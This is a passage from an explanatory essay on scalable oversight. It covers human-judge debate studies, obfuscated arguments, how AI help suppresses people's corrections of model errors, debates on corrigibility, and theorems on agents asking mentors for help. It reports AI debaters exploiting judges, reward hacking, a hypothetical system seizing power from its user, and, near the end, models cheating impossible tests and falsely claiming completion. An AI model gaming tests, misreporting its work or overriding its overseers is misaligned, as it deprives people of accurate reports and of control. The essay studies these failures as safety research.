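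A short debate can also help the judge assess arguments that never came up. Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes two weeks. A skilled opponent would have used its best objection, so if this one fails, the others probably would too.

All of this depends on whether false claims are harder to defend than true ones in front of a human judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suspected that the answer depends on whether the judge's willingness to correct their own biases passes some threshold. A biased judge who reconsiders once somebody points out the bias could reach better verdicts than they would alone, while one who welcomes anything that confirms the bias would lead the systems to supply more confirmation. Irving and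 Askell did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

They proposed testing judges with human debaters. AI systems in 2019 could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, but the uncertainty was about human judges, whom researchers could study immediately. One expert would defend the truth, another would lie, and a judge from outside the field would decide between them. The judge must be able to check something, so a debate about the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless.

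In one of their informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, a judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never found out what the judge was thinking. The organisers then let a judge ask questions, and in the next debate every judge identified the liar. In another trial, a game about a hidden photograph, the honest player usually won, but judges could have exposed a liar by demanding as many details as possible in 15 seconds. An AI system would have no trouble inventing details that quickly, so Irving and Askell warned that people who lie badly could make debate look safer than it is.

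### What happened with human judges

AI systems have since become good enough to take the debaters' place. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments and finds mixed results. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In a 2024 study of AI judges, debate without that advantage did not consistently work better than letting the judges answer alone.

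People often begin with an opinion, and some studies have tested whether debate can correct it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percent after a debate and fell by 1.3 percent after *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom made three statements of up to 100 words. Participants chose between two answers before and after reading the debate, so guessing would be right half the time.

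| What the judges read, and how the researchers counted | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate on the question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first row and in the two votes were statistically significant, but the one in the second row was not. The votes came from regrouping the judges' existing answers, so they are not independent confirmation. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after.

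These results show that a debate can lead people away from a false belief, but they fall far short of reliable oversight. With only about a hundred people per condition, 57.6 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. The judges who read a debate also started well below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Confidence was somewhat informative, as 75 percent of judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right. However, little more than a quarter of the judges were that confident.

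The comparison with consultancy may also make debate look better than it is, because the adviser in Carro and colleagues' experiment had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared other methods of assisting judges with a more natural alternative, in which people consult a strong model that gives its own answer. In two studies, none of the assisted groups did better overall than people who just consulted the model. Such a model is hard to beat when it is usually right. But debate is meant for systems that training has pushed towards persuasive mistakes, and an adviser who argues for either side is more like those systems.

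Judges may also reward style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits for *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an emphasis on whatever the judge had heard first. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

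Liu and colleagues' method of choosing debates makes their result more relevant to security. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. Even this light search using AI judges produced debates that swayed people, much as altered images did. But they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacies. A real debate would allow such rebuttals, which are the main protection debate offers.

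None of these studies trained debaters to persuade human judges, the case Irving and Askell most wanted to know about. Researchers have trained debaters only with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that systems trained through debate exploited errors in their reward less than systems trained on ordinary AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of oversight in four games. In those tests, debate did best of the methods compared at the same gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

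AI judges are cheaper than human judges, but debate does not reliably affect both in the same way. When GPT-5.2 judged Carro and colleagues' debates, its accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that fall could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that a debate format that works with an AI judge will work with people, or the reverse.

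### False arguments in which no step looks wrong

A dishonest debater can also exploit splitting. Suppose a system defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system can tell which. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is false but has to identify the wrong step to win, and a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because many true claims need them. Barnes described this problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in experiments.

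One reply is to require the system defending a claim to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. An honest system can then win without extraordinary effort, but the debate no longer avoids the work of spelling out every detail. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why each part of the code works.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a different reply, in which one system, the *prover*, splits the claim into steps, and the other, the *estimator*, assigns each step a probability. The prover must then pick a step and label its probability too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If the prover can't find a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

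In the example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99.9 percent. These estimates are right on average, and the prover can't show that any particular one is wrong because it doesn't know where the mistake is either. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all 1,000 hold is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so the argument fails to establish the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

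The same estimates would defeat a true claim that needs all 1,000 steps. An honest prover could object only that each probability should be 100 percent instead of 99.9, a difference too small to win a dispute. The method is therefore guaranteed to work for honest provers only when they have a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change with small changes in the probabilities. A program with many overlapping tests might qualify, because no single test is essential. If a true claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, but it could exclude much of the difficult work people want AI systems to do.

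Three of the co-authors later found and corrected a mistake in how an early version of the proof defined stability. The corrected theorem still uses human judgement on the final small questions as its standard of truth. It shows how a judge can avoid being overwhelmed by complexity, but it doesn't help if people consistently misjudge one of the small questions. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. That work also suggests that varied groups of judges might help, at least with errors they don't all share.

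### When help passes on the model's mistakes

Both splitting and debate place an AI system between the person and the question. Shi and colleagues measured what can happen when the system also offers answers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, in tasks such as detecting lies by AI systems, spotting unsafe plans and checking facts. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

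Without help, the groups were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's model Sonnet. But on 12.7 percent of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0 percent of the time.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers in random order, with short reasons but no confidence ratings. In the other, Google's model Gemini divided the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The table compares each kind of help with the answers of the model that provided it.

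| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy where Sonnet was wrong (proposed answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People's accuracy where Gemini was wrong (divided task) | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| People's accuracy on all questions (proposed answers) | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| People's accuracy on all questions (divided task) | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Dividing the task raised people's overall accuracy, but a developer who looked only at that figure would miss that they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Where the model was right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with proposed answers and 11.5 points with divided tasks. With Sonnet's proposals, the share of all questions on which people were right and the model wrong fell from 12.7 to about 7 percent. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with proposed answers and 84.9 percent with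 divided tasks.

These comparisons are between separate studies carried out in July and August 2026, and the records do not establish that the researchers assigned people to them at random. Some of the difference may therefore come from who took part. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the figures can't show which kind is worse. On some factual questions, the helper could not search the web, although the version of the model used for comparison could.

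The study is also a weak test of splitting questions into parts. On one large set of questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the parts, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none for the person to answer. People were mostly reviewing a model's work, but Christiano's method relies on each member forming their own view of a part.

Still, both comparisons point to a loss, which matters for any learner that uses people's answers as evidence. Suppose every question had only two answers, so that anyone who misses Sonnet's mistake agrees with it. Before anybody checks, Sonnet's answer has a 65.3 percent chance of being right. At the rates Shi and colleagues found, agreement from an unaided group would raise that chance to about 69 percent, but agreement from a group that had seen Sonnet's proposals would raise it only to about 66 percent. A learner that treated the second kind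 of agreement as an independent check would become far too confident, and training could reinforce the mistakes people had approved.

Combining the answers afterwards recovered little of what had been lost. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between the person's answer and the model's, across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

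They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, and showing evidence without the model's verdict. In an earlier fact-checking study they cite, people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion. Debate only partly fits these suggestions, because it gives the judge reasons on both sides but also two ready-made answers.

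A developer has no answer key for what a person wants, so they can't count how often an assistant's help kept someone from making a correction. An assistant that drafts someone's preferences and asks them to confirm the draft may record its own guess as their wish. To find out how often this happens, the developer could ask a randomly chosen group to answer without a draft and compare their answers with everyone else's.

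## Whether an aligned system would ask carefully enough

Developers have to impose precautions such as control groups, reworded questions and separate judges. A system that sincerely wanted to serve its user might take them unprompted. Christiano hopes for roughly this in his essay *Corrigibility*, where he says he would like AI systems that help him correct any mistakes he made in building them, avoid unpleasant surprises, and clarify his own preferences. Such a system would choose its questions carefully in order to serve its user well, as a good assistant does.

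For this to protect people whose abilities are insecure, five things have to be true:

- The system wants to avoid errors that its user would regret.
- It understands people well enough to predict which of their answers are unreliable.
- It notices when a decision calls for a question.
- Some question exists that the user can answer soundly and that doesn't distort what they want.
- Asking is affordable, even when competitors ask less.

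All five premises have to hold for the same decision. If each held in 95 percent of important decisions, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 77 percent. The failures probably aren't independent, since a system that misunderstands people will also overlook decisions that matter to them. Some failures would also do no harm. Still, being fairly confident of each premise doesn't justify being confident of the conclusion.

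### What an aligned system is trying to do

An intent-aligned system is trying to do what its user wants, though it may be mistaken about what that is. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "what the user wants". Suppose an assistant goes to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, the phrase describes the assistant's aim, whatever the user turns out to want, so the assistant is trying to do what the user wants. On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the particular thing the user wants, which is oranges. The assistant is trying to buy apples, so on this reading it is not trying to do what the user wants.

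Christiano uses the de dicto reading. In an online exchange in 2018, Dai tested this reading with an example of a much worse mistake. He imagined a system that simulates minds in enough detail for them to suffer, because it has failed to infer that its user would be horrified. Dai's first instinct was to call this system misaligned. Christiano called it aligned but mistaken, and contrasted it with a system that plots to kill everyone and keeps the plot secret because it knows that people don't want this.

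Dai asked how severe a system's errors could be before Christiano would stop saying it was trying to do the right thing. Christiano had no precise answer and thought there might be no sharp line. Dai suggested measuring alignment by how much value a system would achieve with unlimited computing power. Christiano objected that unlimited computing power would remove the errors they were discussing, which come from a system's imperfect model of people.

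The choice of reading matters because it determines how much we can expect from an "aligned" system. On the de dicto reading, such a system aims to avoid regrettable errors almost by definition, but whether it succeeds depends on its competence. Dai worried that people who heard of a solution to "alignment" would assume it covered these errors too.

Good intentions also don't guarantee that a system will keep consulting people. Christiano describes a system that pursues an indirect definition of his long-term values. It would probably take power away from him in the short term, to keep him safer and expand faster. He would call it aligned but not *corrigible*, his word for systems that leave people informed and in control.

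Shah nevertheless thought it useful to separate motivation from competence. He argued that a system that tries to do what people want will make mistakes, but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He expected a well-motivated system to realise easily that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. He was less optimistic about defending people's values against manipulation by others, because the system would need great competence and have no time to acquire it. Dai agreed that a system would easily realise it should help, but thought actually helping would be much harder.

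### Whether it would understand people well enough

People who help one another start with similar brains, but an AI system may have to learn from scratch much of what a human assistant understands without effort. Dai argued that until it does, it must either refuse requests that depend on understanding the user or make many more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano did not think such a system would necessarily be more dangerous than a person. Understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is, and he saw no clear reason why a system of roughly human ability would be worse at it than a person.

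Another participant, who writes as zhukeepa, described an awkward friend who goes on a date with clever replies written on slips of paper and reads from them when he is stuck. It is easy to tell him that the slips are a bad idea, but much harder to explain why in a way that would also steer him away from every similar mistake. zhukeepa feared that a well-intentioned AI system would need this kind of tacit knowledge and might be unable to acquire it.

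Christiano accepted that people have a great deal of tacit knowledge but denied that a system must share it to be safe. A system that doesn't understand what makes a date go well can still recognise that it shouldn't take over the date. He and zhukeepa disagreed mainly about how often a well-meaning system would make a subtle mistake with catastrophic results. zhukeepa expected such mistakes by default, while Christiano thought they were rare. The examples that came to Christiano's mind were more like accidentally starting a nuclear war, and avoiding that takes knowledge of more than human feelings.

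Language models have since become much better at predicting what people will say, which answers part of zhukeepa's worry. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a system could predict how people will answer both versions of the disease problem without knowing which answers to trust.

Armstrong raises a broader objection in *The limits of corrigibility*, arguing that outside a few simple cases, a system can't be strongly corrigible without working out human values. He argues that this matters more as the system's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. For instance, a system may have to decide which facts to mention when it keeps its user informed. If it could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation, forbidding specific tricks would help little, because it could reach the same result by means nobody had thought to forbid. To be careful, it would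 need some idea of which changes of mind its user would welcome.

### Whether it would notice that a decision matters

Christiano's strongest reply is that a system doesn't need to know the right answer to see that it should ask. He listed mistakes a well-meaning system could make, such as signing a permanent agreement with a competitor on poor terms, accepting too high a risk of extinction, or running simulations that turn out to involve terrible suffering. zhukeepa said these were exactly the mistakes he feared, and that a safe system would have to consult its user before taking any such action.

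Christiano answered that a system would flag most of these cases using simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources. He argued that it takes very little sophistication to see that a permanent agreement is important, even if judging which ones are good might take an extraordinary amount. He thought zhukeepa seemed to imagine systems that were brilliant in some ways and implausibly stupid in others. Such systems, he said, would be worse than the machine learning of the time at predicting what a person would consider potentially catastrophic.

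Dai replied that such uneven ability was quite possible. Christiano's own proposal combined machine learning with the method of splitting questions among many people, and a system built that way could be weak wherever either part was weak. Dai also questioned whether irreversibility is a simple idea. Almost nothing can be undone in every physical detail, so an action counts as reversible if what *matters* can be restored. A system that is very unsure what matters will also be unsure which of its actions are reversible.

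The two arguments apply to different cases. A permanent agreement looks important under almost any account of human values. But a simulation that a system runs for a few seconds and deletes may seem to use little compute and do no harm, and it is irreversible only if the simulated minds matter. Christiano conceded that a system might not recognise such a decision as morally important, and so might not realise how valuable it would be to ask.

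The rule for when to interrupt a user doesn't solve this problem either, because two systems with equally good intentions can follow it and act differently. Suppose a wrong decision would be as bad as wasting a million minutes, and a question takes half a minute. If one system estimates a 1 percent chance that the simulated minds matter, it expects to lose 10,000 minutes by guessing, so it asks. If the other estimates a chance of one in ten million, it expects to lose only 0.1 minutes, so it doesn't ask.

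Refusing to act whenever a case is doubtful isn't a safe alternative. Dai imagines a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident, and asks whether it would be acceptable to shut the game down, perhaps after saving a copy that nobody plans to restart. Shutting it down could be a grave harm, but if it is acceptable, a policy of never doing so could waste resources that might have created much more value elsewhere.

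### What mathematics can promise about asking for help

Several theorems describe when a system that asks for help can avoid disaster. They address the problem that some mistakes in trial-and-error learning are permanent. A system that can learn about an action only by taking it can't know in advance whether an untried action is excellent or fatal.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, studied this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). At each step, the agent either acts or lets an advisor act for it. It has a finite list of possible environments and gradually learns which one is real. It acts alone only when it is confident that its action is safe, which it judges partly from what it has seen the advisor do. Kosoy proved a limit on the agent's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible policy.

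An earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, requires only that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. The agent can then become much better than its advisor by learning which of the advisor's safe actions work best.

That version also allows for *corrupt states*, in which the reward signal and the advisor are no longer reliable. A user whom the system has drugged, deceived or made dependent would be in such a state. The agent can't learn by experience that a state is corrupt, because all the evidence may look favourable once it gets there. It must therefore avoid these states, which it can do if the advisor never leads it from a sound state into a corrupt one.

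Kosoy acknowledges that this requirement is unrealistic for people, since it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. She later allowed the advisor a small chance of error. The division into sound and corrupt states also fits gradual influence poorly. The Claude users who came to believe in plots against them did so over dozens of exchanges, and no single exchange clearly took them from a sound state into a corrupt one.

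*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent keeps many models of how the world might work and selects the most probable ones until together they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the selected models. It hands a decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this policy, or when every policy looks worthless in the worst case.

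Such an agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has described to it. Take any event that has never happened. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until that event occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. No evidence can count against this model more than against the true one while the event remains unprecedented. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and the agent avoids the event or calls the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent never being the first to cause the event is at least

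1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the weight that the agent gave to this gloomy model at the start. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 guarantees a probability of at least 99 percent. A β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number.

The result supports Christiano's view that a system can be cautious without moral insight, because novelty alone is enough to make the agent hesitate. In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it needs to consult them falls towards zero. But the protection covers only unprecedented events that a program of limited complexity could detect from the agent's actions and observations. It therefore doesn't cover a change in someone's values that leaves no trace there. And if the mentor has already flattered somebody into a bad decision, the theorem does not rule out the agent doing the same.

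The mentor may also cause the catastrophe, and Cohen and Hutter say that safety depends on trusting the mentor not to. They point out that a mentor may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, but may still be very unlikely to carry it out. Asking "what would you do?" can therefore be safer than asking "is this plan all right?", because the second question requires the mentor to judge whatever plan the system has found. However, the exact method takes too much computation for all but very simple sets of models.

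Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that doesn't need to maintain beliefs about whole worlds. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall safety is the product of these probabilities. They first prove that, in general, any method that asks less and less often over time can come close to guaranteeing a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

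They then show what would make the problem manageable. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a family that is simple enough to learn, and it must carry over between similar situations. For two situations x and y,

loss of safety from doing in x what the mentor would do in y ≤ L × distance between x and y,

where L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, borrowing the mentor's action adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. Under these conditions, the agent's total regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

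An insecure ability can break the second condition. The single message that fooled the otherwise reliable reader differed from its neighbours in only one of its 20 features. If the agent asks about that message, it learns an action that is badly wrong for messages almost identical to it. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover people whose answers depend on how a question is worded, or whose preferences change because of the question.

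The agent also becomes only about as safe as its mentor. A mentor who avoids catastrophe in 99.99 percent of decisions has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it across 10,000 decisions, and an agent that matched the mentor perfectly would have the same chance.

| Result | What the helper must do | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* | Avoid catastrophic actions and corrupt states, and sometimes act almost optimally | Approaches the best possible performance |
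| Cohen and Hutter | Not cause the catastrophe in question | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and probably never causes the catastrophe first |
| Plaut and colleagues | Act in a fixed, learnable way that carries over to similar situations | Becomes nearly as safe as the mentor |

In each case the helper shows the agent what to do, and the agent treats the demonstration as safe or as the standard to match. These cases are good reasons to think that a system could learn *when* to ask, but they rest on the assumption that the help is sound, which it may not be if the helper's abilities are insecure.

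### When the people it asks are wrong

For some decisions, no available person may be able to give a sound answer. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine one such case, the plan to use AI agents for research on making later AI systems safe. They argue that the plan could lead people to deploy a dangerous system that they sincerely believe is safe, even if the agents are not secretly working against the researchers.

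They are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, while deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely check the answer by giving the stronger model a chance to do serious damage, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how relevant these are.

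Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose researchers begin with even odds on whether a new system is safe, and ten papers each double the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, and together provide no more evidence than one would, the probability is still about 33 percent. Researchers who wrongly treat the papers as independent could check every one, find no mistakes, and still underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 300.

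Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to find than those in human research, partly because the agents are trained on human approval. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent could give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents trained on the same data will tend to share their mistakes, and they may produce more work than people can review properly.

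An agent with good intentions would avoid some of this by reporting its doubts instead of hiding them, but it may not have the right doubts. If it learned to judge evidence from people who do so badly, it will sincerely offer them a flawed conclusion, and they will approve it. Bowkis and colleagues consider remedies close to careful querying, such as choosing and training judges, drawing their attention to the important decisions and organising structured deliberation. They think these are probably not enough, because human judgement is too limited. Dividing the work into smaller questions may help, but some of these will be fuzzy too, and no existing method combines answers well when their errors are related.

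The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments. Some of its evidence comes from failures that people did catch, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to find. Science has also corrected many mistaken judgements over time, including the belief that light needs a substance called the aether to travel through. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can correct a mistake this way only if they survive it. They suggest testing their claims on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, to measure how much a given method helps the non-experts.

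A system may also weaken its user's judgement by helping too quickly. Dai's worry that people's moral development may not keep up with new powers and new pleasures is a particular problem for a system that relies on asking, because it can get an honest yes before every change and still do damage. Suppose each change leaves 98 percent of a person's earlier judgements as they were. After 50 changes, only about 36 percent of the original judgements would be left. Some of the difference might be growth that the person would have welcomed from the start and some might be damage, but the system couldn't tell which from their answers along the way.

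Dai also expects AI to speed up the invention of new technologies more than the understanding of how to use them wisely. Slowing down would give people time to reflect, but he and others disagree about how far to trust reflection. Another participant argued that reflection is the dangerous part, because a grand theory can persuade someone to support mass killing despite their gut feeling that it is wrong. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience and offer little guidance on questions like what people owe to the creatures in the computer game.

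He has proposed that a system's final goal refer to what a group of idealised people would conclude, rather than to the answers of the people around it. The idealised people could be, for instance, exact simulations of people living in a safe and familiar environment, out of reach of manipulation. The system would learn from real people at first, because they are the best available evidence of what the idealised group would say. If real people's values became corrupted, it could eventually stop relying on them.

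Shah said that in many circumstances he would trust real people living through a situation more than idealised people imagining it from a distance. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement, and Shah accepted this. The proposal protects the standard from the system's influence, much as Armstrong and colleagues' fixed default protects a goal from rigging. But it also lets a system overrule everyone alive based on what it thinks imaginary people would say, and the system would need an excellent model of people to do that safely.

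### What asking costs

Questions take up people's time, and a fast system makes many decisions. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 decisions a day for a company, and each question takes half a minute to answer. Asking about 1 percent of the decisions would take somebody 50 minutes a day, and asking about 10 percent would take more than eight hours. A competitor whose system never asked would save that time and, on most days, might see no harm.

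The theorems are some reason for hope, since the agent asks less often as it learns. But Cohen and Hutter's guarantees on performance and asking hold only in the limit, and they don't specify when the agent will have learned enough. The world is also changing quickly, partly because of AI, so a system may keep encountering situations in which it should ask again.

Competition could also lead an aligned system to take risks knowingly. In one case Christiano listed, a system understands that its simulations might involve suffering but runs them anyway to avoid falling behind. He doesn't regard this as a failure of alignment, because people would face the same problem with or without AI. That seems right as a matter of definition, but the user still gets an outcome they would regret. Dai adds that systems whose owners have simple goals, or think they do, have an advantage because they have less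 to ask about and can spend more of their effort on influencing other people.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, already reflects this trade-off. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and it treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. On long tasks, it encourages Claude to find ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person, but it says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. This is close to Christiano's view that irreversibility identifies most of the cases worth checking.

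The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulation or by selective emphasis. They also tell it to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. The rule about agendas fits deliberate manipulation better than honest error, because a system that misleads someone while sincerely trying to help them has no agenda of its own. Anthropic's disclosure test comes closer to covering that case, but it works only if the system realises it is influencing the person.

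There is little evidence on whether systems follow such rules, and some of it is discouraging. An impossible task is one of the clearest reasons to go back to the user. Yet Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' reports that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These tasks were deliberately extreme, and the figures don't measure how often the models would ask a useful question in ordinary work. They do show that a capable model can fail to go back to its user even when it needs no moral insight to see that it should.
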